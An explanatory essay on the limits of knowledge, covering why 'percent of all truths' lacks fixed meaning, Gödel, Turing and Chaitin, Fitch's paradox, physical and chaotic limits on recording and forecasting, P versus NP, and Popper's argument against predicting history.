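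Catterson suggests that truth is more like water than like llamas. Llamas in a field can be counted, but a cup of water doesn't contain a definite number of waters, since half of it is also water. If truth divides as freely as water, it has no definite number of pieces for Grim to count. Catterson uses this to defend omniscience, understood as knowledge of a single undivided whole. Grim later proposed, with the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, that there is a totality of truths, but that it isn't an ordinary set because what belongs to it is partly indeterminate. Catterson objects that the claim that God knows every truth might then be neither determinately true nor determinately false.

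Plantinga's first reply seems enough to make sense of knowing *every* truth, because we can check that claim one truth at a time. It doesn't help much with knowing *almost every* truth, because that claim needs a measure to compare how much someone knows with how much they don't.

### Why "99% of truths" has no fixed meaning

Percentages fail even for infinite totals much smaller than those in Grim's argument. For example, the sentences that people could write in a given language with a finite alphabet form a single infinite list, which could be ordered by length and then alphabetically.

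Logicians usually count "most As are Bs" as true when the As that are Bs outnumber the As that aren't, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantifiers and Quantification* explains. This test works for voters or trees, but it fails when both groups are infinite and the same size, because neither outnumbers the other.

Both the known and the unknown would be infinite for a realistic advanced knower. Anyone who can add knows, or can work out on request, infinitely many truths, such as 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 2 = 3. Gödel's theorem, discussed below, leaves infinitely many others that any given theory can't prove. Someone who wants to know what share of the list is known might look at the first hundred entries, then the first thousand, and see what the share approaches. But the result depends entirely on the order of the list:

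| Order of the list | Share known in the long run |
|---|---|
| One known truth, one unknown, one known, one unknown, and so on | One half |
| One known and one unknown, then one known and two unknown, then one known and three unknown, and so on | 0 |
| One unknown and one known, then one unknown and two known, then one unknown and three known, and so on | 1 |

All three lists contain the same truths, each once, and the knower knows the same ones in every list. In the second, the knower knows about 2% of the first 5,150 entries and 0.2% of the first 501,500. In a list with 99 known truths for every unknown one, the knower would know 99% of the entries.

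### Measures that do work

The simplest repair is to restrict the questions to a fixed list. It makes sense to say that biologists have read 99% of a particular genome, because a genome has a finite number of letters. But the claim covers only what is on the list. A civilisation could answer every question on a list drawn up in 1850 without ever learning of DNA.

Another repair is to weight truths by importance, with weights that add up to 1, and score a knower by the total weight of the truths it knows. Suppose the most important truth gets a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on. The first seven truths would then add up to 127/128, so a knower with only those would have more than 99% of all knowledge. These weights are extreme, but for any infinite list of truths whose weights add up to 1, a finite number of truths makes up more than 99% of the total, because the weights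 remaining after that point in the list must eventually add up to less than 1%.

So even a finite mind could have near-complete knowledge in the weighted sense. But there is no agreed scale of importance, so a physicist and a historian could agree about exactly what a civilisation knew and yet give it scores of 99% and 5%. The weighted measure can still be useful, but anyone who uses it should publish the weights along with the score.

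Counting only sentences up to a fixed length avoids having to judge which truths are important. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ possible strings of up to 100 characters. Because that number is finite, a civilisation knows a well-defined share of the true sentences among them. The share depends on the language, since a fact that takes 90 characters in one language may take 110 in another.

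The length measure also counts many sentences that add nothing new. If A is a known truth, then "A or B" is just as certain, whatever B is. And if the knower doesn't know a truth U, then it doesn't know "U and A" either, for any truth A. Each truth, known or unknown, therefore generates a vast number of longer truths with the same status, and it's hard to see why the resulting percentage should matter.

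Restricted lists seem the most useful of these measures, because people can check them and can see what they leave out.

### What Gödel, Turing and Chaitin exclude

Mathematics has its own limits, even for a single well-defined list of statements about whole numbers. Grim illustrates them with an idealised knower that starts with some basic truths, including those of arithmetic, and knows everything that follows from them by ordinary logic. There may be infinitely many basic truths, but a computer must be able to list them. Grim says that knowing this much already prevents such a being from knowing everything.

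The reason is Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. Let S be a theory of this kind, and suppose that everything it proves is true. Gödel showed how to write a statement G about whole numbers that is true exactly when S contains no proof of G. If S proved G, then G would be false, which contradicts our assumption. So S doesn't prove G, and G is true. Mathematicians can add G as a new axiom, but there will be another truth that the enlarged theory can't prove. The same holds if they add infinitely many such axioms, as long as a computer could list them.

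Alan Turing proved a closely related result in 1936. Some computer programs eventually halt, and others run for ever. Turing showed that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will halt. If such a program, H, existed, someone could use it to write another program, D, which reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when run on its own text. If the program halts, D runs for ever, and if it doesn't, D halts. D would then halt on its own text exactly if it didn't halt, so H can't exist. *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* treats Cantor's theorem, Russell's paradox and the liar paradox as instances of one pattern, which Turing's proof also follows.

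Turing's result also explains why no theory like S could be complete. If S proved every truth about which programs halt, and no falsehoods, a computer could determine whether any given program halts by going through the proofs in S until it found one showing that the program halts or that it doesn't. Turing proved that no program can do this for every case.

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin put a number on how much a theory can settle. Write programs as strings of 0s and 1s, in a code where no complete program is the beginning of another, and generate one by tossing a coin for each digit. The probability that the resulting program halts is

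Ω = Σ 2^(−|p|)

where the sum covers every program *p* that halts, and |*p*| is the number of digits in *p*. Ω is a definite number between 0 and 1, and its binary digits contain a remarkable amount of information. Anyone who had the first N of them could find out whether each program of up to N digits halts. They would run all programs side by side and add 2^(−|p|) to a running total whenever one halted. Once the total reached the number given by the first N digits, no other program of N digits or fewer could ever halt, because it would add at least 2^(−N) and push the total above Ω.

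Chaitin proved that if a program of *n* binary digits can generate all of a theory's theorems, and those theorems are true, the theory settles at most *n* + *c* digits of Ω, where *c* depends only on the programming language. To settle a million digits beyond that limit, mathematicians would need about a million digits' worth of new axioms. A faster computer or a cleverer proof wouldn't help, because the information isn't in the axioms they started with.

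These theorems concern what one theory or one program can do across infinitely many cases. None of them shows that a particular question must stay unanswered forever. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed, for example, that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, but some stronger theories prove it and others refute it. Set theorists disagree about which of these theories to believe. For any single digit of Ω, there is likewise a theory that gives the right answer, if only because someone could add the answer as an axiom, but the difficulty in both cases is knowing which axioms are true.

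Grim discusses Solomon Feferman's attempt to get round this. Feferman started with a theory of arithmetic and added axioms that, roughly, assert the reliability of what came before. He repeated this through an infinite series of stages, and then through infinitely many more beyond it. The resulting progression of theories proves every truth of elementary arithmetic. But there are many routes through the later stages, and they lead to different theorems even when they go equally far. A knower would have to choose the right route, and couldn't work out which one that is from the theories alone.

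R. G. Jeroslow tried a different approach with "experimental logics", which Grim describes as models of ideal learners rather than ideal knowers. These systems can withdraw an axiom that turns out badly and try another, much as scientists do. This trial and error makes the limits more flexible but doesn't remove them. Jeroslow showed that no such system can be consistent, settle down eventually, accept the consequences of its own beliefs, and also reach every truth of the form "all numbers pass this test", where the test is one a computer can carry out.

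In mathematics, the theorems rule out both a single theory that proves every truth and a mechanical method that answers every question. They don't rule out near-complete knowledge by a weighted measure, because a finite number of truths makes up 99% of the weight, and some finite list of true axioms would prove them all. The theorems also don't show that any famous open problem is out of reach. The Riemann hypothesis stayed open for 167 years before Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026.

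### A knower that is one truth short

Fitch's paradox, a proof the logician Frederic Fitch published in 1963, applies to every kind of truth and needs no mathematics. Suppose Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs on his head when he died, and nobody ever finds this out. Then the sentence "Caesar had an even number of hairs, and nobody ever knows it" is true.

Could anyone know that sentence? Write *p* for the claim about Caesar's hairs and K*p* for "someone, at some time, knows that *p*". The proof takes four lines:

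1. Suppose someone knows the whole sentence: K(*p* and not K*p*).
2. Whoever knows that two things are both true knows each of them, so K*p* and K(not K*p*).
3. People can only know what is true, so the second half of line 2 gives: not K*p*.
4. This contradicts the K*p* in line 2, so nobody can know the sentence.

A barber in 44 BC could presumably have counted the hairs, but then someone would have known the number, and the sentence would have been false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* gives the general result that if there is an unknown truth, there is a truth that nobody could possibly know. Philosophers call it a paradox because the proof leads from the modest-sounding claim that every truth is knowable to the absurd-sounding claim that every truth is known by someone at some time.

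No knower can therefore miss exactly one truth. Suppose a machine will eventually know every truth except *p*, and nobody else will ever know *p*. Then it also misses the truth "*p*, and nobody ever knows it". But the machine would need to learn only *p* to close both gaps, because the second sentence would then be false.

The paradox also doesn't stop a knower from recognising that it is ignorant. It can know that Caesar had either an even or an odd number of hairs, and that nobody will ever find out which. But it can't identify the particular truth it is missing. If its ignorance is temporary, it can identify that truth later. On Tuesday, for example, it can know that *p* was true on Monday and that it didn't know this then.

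Fitch's proof therefore shows that if some truths are never known, some truths are unknowable. This is a weak objection to near-complete knowledge, because the unknowable truths the proof produces are by-products of ordinary gaps in knowledge.

### Whether answers produce questions faster than answers

Even if no theorem rules out near-complete knowledge, questions might multiply so fast that answers never catch up. Kevin Kelly argues for this in *The Expansion of Ignorance*, a post on his blog The Technium. He takes the rising numbers of scientific papers and patents as evidence that knowledge is growing exponentially. But every answer, he writes, "breeds at least two new questions", so the number of questions also grows exponentially, and faster. He defines ignorance as the gap between the two curves and infers that it grows exponentially too, which would mean that science mainly expands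 our ignorance.

The two curves don't follow from the claim about two new questions. Suppose people start with Q₀ questions, and each answer raises *m* new ones. After A answers, the number of questions they have ever asked is

Q = Q₀ + mA

If *m* is 2, then in the long run questions grow at the same percentage rate as answers. Suppose there were 1,000 questions at the start. After 1,000 answers, 3,000 questions have been asked and a third of them answered. After 100,000 answers, 201,000 have been asked and just under half answered. The number of open questions keeps rising, as Kelly says, but so does the share that people have answered. For that share to fall towards zero, *m* would have to keep growing.

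If *m* is below 1, however, people eventually run out of questions. With *m* at 0.9, people who started with 1,000 questions would have none left after 10,000 answers. Kelly's conclusion therefore depends on a number that nobody has measured. He supports the curve for answers with counts of papers and patents, but he has no comparable count of questions.

It also seems wrong to equate ignorance with open questions. In 1600 nobody wondered what most of the matter in the universe was made of, but people were at least as ignorant of it as physicists are now. By Kelly's definition, a civilisation that had never asked a question would have no ignorance. He is more convincing when he writes that telescopes and microscopes let people "spy into" their ignorance. That describes discovering ignorance that already existed, which is a kind of progress.

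Rescher defended a more careful version of the idea, which he took from Immanuel Kant. In this version, each answer to a question about the world opens up new questions, because questions rest on assumptions. Nobody could ask what Jupiter's moons were made of until Galileo had seen them, or how a gene copies itself until biologists had the concept of a gene. Old questions can also lapse. Chemists no longer ask how much phlogiston a metal contains, because they concluded that it doesn't exist.

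If Rescher's principle is right, a civilisation never runs out of questions about the world. That rules out a complete science, but not a nearly complete one, because the principle puts no lower limit on the number or importance of new questions. A civilisation could have a billion answers and one open question, with each new answer raising one new question. The principle would still hold, and the civilisation would know the answer to almost every question it had ever thought to ask.

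Testing these claims by counting questions and answers runs into the difficulty that Catterson raised about truths. "Which elements are there from hydrogen to oganesson?" could count as one question or as 118, one for each place in the table. "Where will Mars be?" could count as one question or as one for every minute of the next thousand years. Newton's law of gravity, published in 1687, looks like a single answer, but it answered, to a good approximation, an unlimited number of questions about planets, tides and comets, and raised a much smaller number about what gravity is. Answers therefore far outnumbered questions in 1687 if each planetary position is counted separately, but the opposite may be true if only fundamental questions are counted.

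On a restricted list, the counting problem mostly goes away, and questions can run out. When chemists filled the last gap below element 118, they didn't discover new gaps between the known elements. They did find other kinds of questions, such as how long the heaviest nuclei last and whether still heavier ones could be stable.

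## Physical limits on recording and forecasting the world

Even if physicists knew every law of nature, they would still have to measure things, store the results and calculate with them to find out how many grains of sand lay on a beach at noon, or whether a certain roof will leak next March. Physics limits all of these steps.

### How much a part can record about the whole

A memory of three bits has eight possible states. It can't record how four coins landed, because they can land in 16 ways. At least two of those ways must share a record, and someone who reads that record can't tell which of them happened.

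No memory that is part of the world it records can hold an exact record of whichever state the whole world is in. If the memory has M distinguishable states, meaning states that some measurement could tell apart, and the rest of the world has R, then the whole world has M × R states. Each state of the memory must therefore represent, on average, R states of the whole. This limit applies whether or not a knower could keep a full record of itself.

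In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated the limits on speed and memory for a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre that uses all its mass as energy for computing. A system with energy E can move from one distinguishable state to another at most 2E/(πħ) times a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For one kilogram, that is about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. The number of states available to that much energy in one litre limits the memory to about 2 × 10³¹ bits. Such a computer would be a ball of radiation at more than half a billion degrees, so these figures are theoretical upper limits.

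Even Lloyd's computer could store the exact state of only about 50,000 litres of room-temperature water, a fiftieth of an Olympic swimming pool. The measured entropy of water at that temperature implies that specifying the exact state of one litre takes about 4 × 10²⁶ bits.

Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe holds about 10⁹⁰ bits in matter and radiation, and can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. Copying those bits onto one-litre computers of this kind would require about 5 × 10⁵⁸ kilograms of computers, roughly 300,000 times the mass of all the ordinary matter in the observable universe.

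These limits matter much less for facts on a human scale. Recording the position of every person on Earth, to the nearest metre, for every second of a century would take about 10²¹ bits, less than a ten-billionth of the one-kilogram computer's capacity. Lloyd's figures thus rule out an exact record of everything but leave plenty of room for most of what historians would want to know.

### Whether the world could be compressed

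The world may be simpler than it looks. The first million digits of pi take a million characters to write out, but a program of a few lines can generate them. Similarly, if the universe began in a simple state and has followed deterministic laws ever since, those laws and the starting state might completely describe its history and still fit in a notebook.

Most states have no such short description. There are fewer short strings of 0s and 1s than long ones, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. But our universe may not be typical. Cosmologists have good evidence that it was very smooth when it was young, so the counting argument doesn't refute the reply.

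A bigger problem for this reply is that the notebook would be hard to use. Its owner would have to work out the exact starting state from evidence that survives today, then calculate forward through 13.8 billion years to answer a question about a roof. Without a shortcut, that could take about as many operations as the universe has performed. The notebook would contain the answer only in the sense that the axioms of arithmetic contain a theorem nobody has proved. If the laws involve real chance, the notebook would also need to list the outcome of every chance event.

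### The prediction horizon

Forecasters usually start from approximate measurements and hope for an approximately correct forecast. In a chaotic system, this works only for a while, because small errors grow exponentially.

Let δ be the error in the first measurement. After a time t, the error is roughly δe^(λt), where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. Let Δ be the error at which the forecast becomes no better than a guess from long-run averages. The forecast reaches that point at the time T when

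δe^(λT) = Δ

Dividing by δ, taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ)

Because δ is inside the logarithm, greater precision adds little time to the forecast. A thousandfold improvement adds ln(1000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, however precise the measurement already was. The value of 1/λ depends on the system. For the inner planets, it is about five million years according to the astronomer Jacques Laskar's calculations, so a thousandfold improvement adds around 35 million years.

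*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) gives a faster example. Take a number, square it, subtract 1.9, and repeat this once a second. If the number is a position in metres and the first measurement is wrong by one ångström, about the width of an atom, the forecast fails after 49 seconds. If the measurement is a million times more precise, the forecast fails after 74 seconds. Even reducing the error to the Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, makes the forecast last only about three times as long as the first one.

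The weather may be harder to forecast than the formula suggests. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* cites research that puts the limit for local forecasts at 15 or 16 days, however much data forecasters collect. One explanation is that errors grow faster in small eddies than in large storms. The error growth rate λ then rises as forecasters measure finer detail, so each improvement extends the forecast by less than the one before. Even endless improvements can then add up to a finite extension, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on never exceeds 2.

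### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) of the research group AI Impacts use chaos to examine how much a superintelligence could predict. They argue that a mind with unlimited memory and computing power, but still bound by the laws of physics, would hit a low ceiling on some tasks. They report that weather simulations do worse after about ten days than a guess based on the local historical climate, and that more intelligence can't recover information missing from the first measurement.

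*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) considers a simple case in which three round disks stand in a triangle on a frictionless table. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gaps between them, L, are 5 cm. Two balls travelling on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart hit the first disk at slightly different points, where its surface faces in directions that differ by at least d/R radians. Reflection doubles this difference, so by the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2Ld/R, or 5d, apart.

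Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. After 12 bounces, an error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, grows to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the middle of a disk while the other missed it.

Heninger says that nobody could do better, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely an object can have both a position and a velocity. This is wrong for something as heavy as a pinball. The position of an 80-gram ball could be certain to about 10⁻¹⁷ metres without making its velocity seriously uncertain, and gravitational-wave detectors already register movements of their mirrors smaller than a proton. At that precision, the formula gives about 22 bounces instead of 12. But the ten extra bounces require ten million times the precision, so the corrected number supports Heninger's general point well.

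Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact course isn't. Nobody may ever be able to say this far ahead whether it will rain in Nairobi on 1 June 2090, but anyone can look up how often it rains there in June. They also point out that in some systems the statistics themselves drift unpredictably, and that others can settle into quite different patterns depending on how they start. They suspect that chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour unpredictable too. There is evidence that single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, but it isn't yet clear how much this affects what a person does.

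### Steering what nobody can forecast

Good pinball players can keep a ball in play for a very long time, even though they can't forecast a dozen bounces. Heninger explains that they catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps where its motion isn't chaotic. One commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *You can't predict a game of pinball* thinks this explanation concedes the argument. An agent that can act doesn't have to forecast far ahead, and because a chaotic system is so sensitive, small pushes can have large effects on it.

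The commenter's best example is the hot plasma in a fusion reactor. It is extremely chaotic and would disperse within milliseconds if left alone, but fast and fairly simple controllers hold it in place. Fast control, accurate prediction and powerful intervention can partly substitute for one another, so an agent that reacts very quickly can manage with poor forecasts and weak interventions.

By Heninger's numbers, if an agent can correct the ball's path after every bounce, errors grow only fivefold between corrections. The agent can then keep the ball within 2 cm of its course indefinitely by measuring and correcting to within 4 mm each time. A forecaster who measures once to within 4 mm and never intervenes can no longer predict the ball's path after a single bounce.

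Steering works when an agent can reach the system, measure and act faster than errors grow, and push harder than the disturbances do. The agent must also keep making corrections, because errors start growing again as soon as it stops. An opponent of similar strength could defeat the effort. Nobody can steer a distant star or past weather. Hurricanes are an intermediate case. The commenter suggests disrupting or redirecting them, or changing tax and insurance rules decades in advance so that fewer people build houses on the coast. The new rules would make the storm's path matter less without making it any easier to predict.

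Steering also moves some of the uncertainty into the agent's own actions. Someone with a good thermostat can predict in July that the living room will be at 20 degrees on a given night in January, but not when the boiler will switch on, because that depends on the weather.

The steering reply therefore answers claims about power well, but is weaker against claims about knowledge. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* concludes that superintelligent machines may be only slightly more capable than people, because they could see only slightly further ahead. That doesn't follow if the machines can intervene. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos sets real limits but argues that such a machine could still outsmart humanity. It could do so without knowing next month's weather.

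### Quantum chance

A gram of uranium-238 contains about 2.5 × 10²¹ atoms, and about 12,400 of them decay each second. Physicists can forecast that number to within a per cent or so, but they cannot predict which atoms will decay next, because quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for such events. A Geiger counter turns a single decay into an audible click, and chaos can amplify equally small events until they affect the weather.

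Physicists disagree about what these probabilities mean, and the disagreement changes what a knower would be missing:

- On views where measurement brings about one result by chance, nothing in the earlier state of the world fixes which atom decays. A perfect record of the present would not contain the answer.
- In David Bohm's theory, particles always have definite positions and move deterministically. The answer exists in advance, but under the theory's standard assumptions nobody can learn the positions well enough to beat the usual odds.
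- In Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation, the atom both decays and doesn't, in different branches of reality. The laws are deterministic, and a knower could in principle know everything that will happen across all branches. "Which result will I see?" would still have no single answer, because different successors of the knower will see different results.

The three have given a forecaster the same odds in every experiment so far. Heninger describes a quantum version of the pinball calculation in which the wave that represents the ball spreads with each bounce, until the ball has some chance of being almost anywhere on the board. Better computing would describe the wave more exactly but would not predict where the ball will turn up.

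Everett's interpretation also suits the notebook reply best. The universe as a whole might have a very short description, since the notebook would need no list of chance outcomes. But a knower describing its own branch would have to add that list, which would be enormous.

Quantum mechanics also rules out an exact record of the present, even with unlimited storage. No one can determine the complete state of a single unknown particle, because measuring one property disturbs others.

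### Signals that haven't arrived yet

Light travels about 26 billion kilometres in a day. To be certain what will happen in Lima at this time tomorrow, a forecaster would need to know the present state of everything within that distance, because anything there could send out a signal that affects Lima by then. But information from the edge of that region also takes a day to reach Lima, so it arrives no earlier than the effects it would be used to predict.

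A station a light-year away in space could detect a burst of radiation heading for Earth, but its warning would travel no faster than the burst and so couldn't arrive first. The station would help against slower dangers, such as asteroids, which astronomers can often spot years ahead.

Even in a deterministic world with no chaos, the light-speed limit would prevent forecasts from being certain, though it would usually make them only slightly less accurate. Astronomers can forecast eclipses centuries ahead because anything massive enough to disturb the Moon is very unlikely to arrive without notice. They assume that the solar system's surroundings will stay as quiet as they have been, a reasonable assumption that they cannot check in time.

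A large civilisation would also have trouble pooling its knowledge. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so news of a discovery at one edge would take about 100,000 years to reach the other. The members of a civilisation that filled the galaxy could together know a vast number of facts about the present, but no single member could look up most of them while they still described the present.

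### Evidence that disappears

The expansion of the universe is speeding up, and if the acceleration continues as it is, light emitted today by galaxies more than about 17 billion light-years away will never reach Earth. The observable universe has a radius of about 46 billion light-years, so around 95% of its volume lies beyond that distance. Astronomers can see galaxies there as they were billions of years ago, but nobody on Earth will ever learn what is happening in them now.

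In 2007 the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Robert Scherrer predicted that the expansion of the universe will also erase evidence astronomers already have. In roughly 100 billion years, the galaxies in our small group will have merged into one, and every galaxy outside it will have faded from view. Expansion will stretch the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang until it can't get through the thin gas between the stars. Stars will also have made so much helium that it hides how much the Big Bang produced. Astronomers of that time could reason correctly from their observations and still conclude that they live in a single galaxy in an unchanging, otherwise empty universe.

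The prediction may be slightly too pessimistic. The astrophysicist Abraham Loeb suggested in 2011 that future astronomers could rediscover the expansion by tracking stars thrown out of their galaxy, since the expansion would carry them away. A civilisation that had kept records from our time would also know about the Big Bang, though its later members would have to trust the records. A civilisation without such records could have the best possible telescopes and still start too late to find the evidence, so what can be learned about the past depends partly on when observation begins.

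### Knowing the rules without knowing what follows

Even with the laws of physics, exact data and enough memory, a forecaster would still have to do the calculations. The equations that describe flowing water and air date from the mid-19th century, according to Quanta Magazine, but it took until 2026 to settle whether their solutions can develop a point where the fluid moves infinitely fast.

Adding computing power often brings smaller and smaller gains. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* reports an experiment in which the chess program Stockfish chose moves in 100 half-played games while searching more and more positions. Beyond about half a million positions, doubling the search changed the chosen move only about 5% of the time. But the experiment judged moves against Stockfish's own deepest search, so it couldn't detect good moves that Stockfish would never have rated highly. The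 same paper mentions that AlphaZero, a program built on a neural network, decisively beat Stockfish in a 1,000-game match, so a different method can succeed where extra computing adds little.

Whether better methods always exist is close to the question computer scientists call P versus NP. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains it with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can easily check a proposed group by looking up its 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every possible group. P = NP would mean that whenever a computer can check solutions quickly, it can also find them quickly. "Quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

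Whether P = NP matters for knowledge because a computer can quickly check a fully written-out proof. If P = NP and there were a practical method, a computer could find a proof of any reasonable length about as easily as it can check one. That would be the nearest thing to a knowledge singularity in mathematics, although Gödel's theorem would still apply.

P versus NP was still open when Fortnow wrote on 3 December 2026. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP and doesn't expect to live to see a proof, "by man or machine". *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that another leading theorist, Scott Aaronson, wrote in late November that a proof "is not far".

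Two results from this autumn help to explain the disagreement. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a version of P ≠ NP that concerns building polynomials by addition and multiplication. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) calls this the most important result of the year in the field, but says that it provides no technique for handling everything an ordinary computer can do. Ordinary computers may have much faster methods than addition and multiplication allow.

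The other result went in the opposite direction, refuting the exponential time hypothesis, which many researchers had assumed was true. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of values satisfies a list of conditions, each on three yes-or-no variables. Under the hypothesis, solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI refuted this in October with a method whose running time grows more slowly. Anthropic published its own refutation soon afterwards, and within about a month Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had a simpler, 18-page one, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

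OpenAI's method gives no practical speedup. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that any computer could store. It also does not give a faster way to find the shortest route through a list of cities.

We would therefore learn less about a future knower from a proof that P ≠ NP than people might expect. The proof would concern the hardest cases as problems grow without limit, and computers might still do well on the cases people care about. A proof that P = NP could also have little practical use if the method were too slow. Lloyd's estimate gives a more concrete limit, because trying every combination of 400 yes-or-no variables takes about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ steps, more than the observable universe can have performed since the Big Bang. A knower would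 need a method that skips nearly all of the combinations, and some problems may have no such method.

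## Why future discoveries resist prediction

Better instruments and faster computers could improve forecasts of the weather and the planets' movements, but the philosopher of science Karl Popper argued that no equipment could make history predictable in the same way. People act on what they know, so later events depend partly on later discoveries, which nobody can know in advance.

### Popper's argument

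Popper was attacking what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which social scientists can work out what will happen next. Marxism was his main example. He summarised his case in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which the blog post *Yuval Noah Harari and Karl Popper ("The Misery of Historicism" (I))* (2024) reproduces. The core of it has three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
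2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper concluded that there can't be a theory of history that works like theoretical physics, and that historicism "collapses". Herbert Marcuse, reviewing the book in *Historical Laws* (1959), thought this conclusion was premature and complained that he often couldn't tell whose theory Popper was attacking.

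*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who warned that population growth would lead to mass starvation. Malthus reasoned from the science of his day and couldn't allow for what people later learned about growing food, managing land and limiting births. Marx had an extra problem because his own books added to what people knew. Capitalists could read them, learn which weaknesses were supposed to destroy capitalism, and address them.

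Most of the dispute is about step 2. Popper found it convincing: if knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He admitted that this isn't a proof, but said he also had one, which concerns a scientist or a machine trying to predict its own future results (discussed below). He thought the proof applied equally to whole societies of predictors, in which case a civilisation couldn't avoid the problem by dividing the forecasting among its members.

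Popper ruled out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge influences it. He allowed that economists, for example, can predict what will happen under stated conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought most predictions in natural science are conditional in this way. Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, which is not true of human society. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* suggests that Popper's argument is also compatible with the work of researchers such as Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of social change and tests them against historical data.

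The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave step 2 its best-known illustration. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is, so the forecaster describes a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle. In describing the wheel, the forecaster has invented it, so its invention is no longer in the future. A vaguer forecast, such as that people will find an easier way to move heavy loads, avoids this problem but wouldn't help anyone foresee specific consequences such as war chariots.

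### Questions nobody can ask yet

Rescher's point that questions rest on assumptions also applies to the future, so we can't predict the questions of future science any better than its answers. In *The problem of future knowledge* (2012), he points out that the ancients couldn't have wondered whether a sword contained carbon or conducted electricity, because they had neither concept. Other questions arise by accident. Louis Pasteur was studying chicken cholera when he inoculated some chickens with a weak culture by mistake. They fell ill but recovered, and later they survived a fresh culture strong enough to kill an ordinary chicken. Pasteur then turned to studying this protection.

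Rescher claims only that we can't foresee the new part of future knowledge. People a century from now will presumably still know that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, and at least roughly what the speed of sound is.

The physicist David Deutsch, who builds on Popper, distinguishes prediction from prophecy in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). A prediction follows from a good explanation of how something works, while a prophecy is a claim to know what nobody can know yet, such as the effects of ideas nobody has thought of. A player of Russian roulette can calculate the risk from the known number of chambers and bullets. Deutsch thinks nobody can do this for the future of civilisation, because nobody can list the possible outcomes. People in 1900, for example, had never thought of the internet, so they had no view on how likely it was.

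Deutsch also holds that problems never run out. In his view, any theory may contain errors, every solution leads to new and better problems, and people will always be near the beginning of what there is to know. If he is right, no civilisation will ever have near-complete knowledge, and Popper's argument will always apply. But a claim about what researchers will still be finding in a million years looks like prophecy by Deutsch's own standard. He would presumably reply that it follows from an explanation of how knowledge grows. That explanation supports the view that any theory might be wrong, but it doesn't show that every theory is wrong. Some future theory of physics might therefore need no correction, even if nobody can be certain of it.

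### What a forecaster can know in advance

The wheel suits Popper's argument unusually well because anyone who can describe a wheel has mostly invented it. Stating a mathematical result, by contrast, is usually easier than proving it. For 167 years mathematicians could state the Riemann hypothesis exactly, and anyone could predict that somebody would prove it, without getting any closer to a proof. Similarly, physicists described the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 48 years later.

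In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev used his periodic table to predict an undiscovered element with an atomic weight of about 72 and a density about 5.5 times that of water. Clemens Winkler found germanium in 1886, and both figures were close. A defender of Popper can say that the important discovery was the periodic table itself, which nobody had predicted. That seems fair. People can often predict discoveries that fill gaps in an existing framework, but have much more trouble predicting the next framework.

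Vaguer forecasts are also more likely to be right. Rescher compares them to guesses about a tree's height. Someone may be quite sure that a tree is 25 feet tall, give or take five feet, and almost certain if the margin is ten. According to Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, some people in the early twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build a set. H. G. Wells did even better with atomic energy. In his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), scientists learn to release it in 1933, and wars with atomic bombs follow. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had read the novel, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933.

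Wells guessed the date luckily but got the mechanism wrong, since his bombs go on exploding for weeks. He could also draw on published research on radioactivity, so part of the discovery had already been made. Even so, he did better than Robert Millikan, a Nobel laureate in physics, who wrote that there was very probably no appreciable amount of subatomic energy to tap. Rescher cites Millikan to show how badly even the best-qualified people forecast science.

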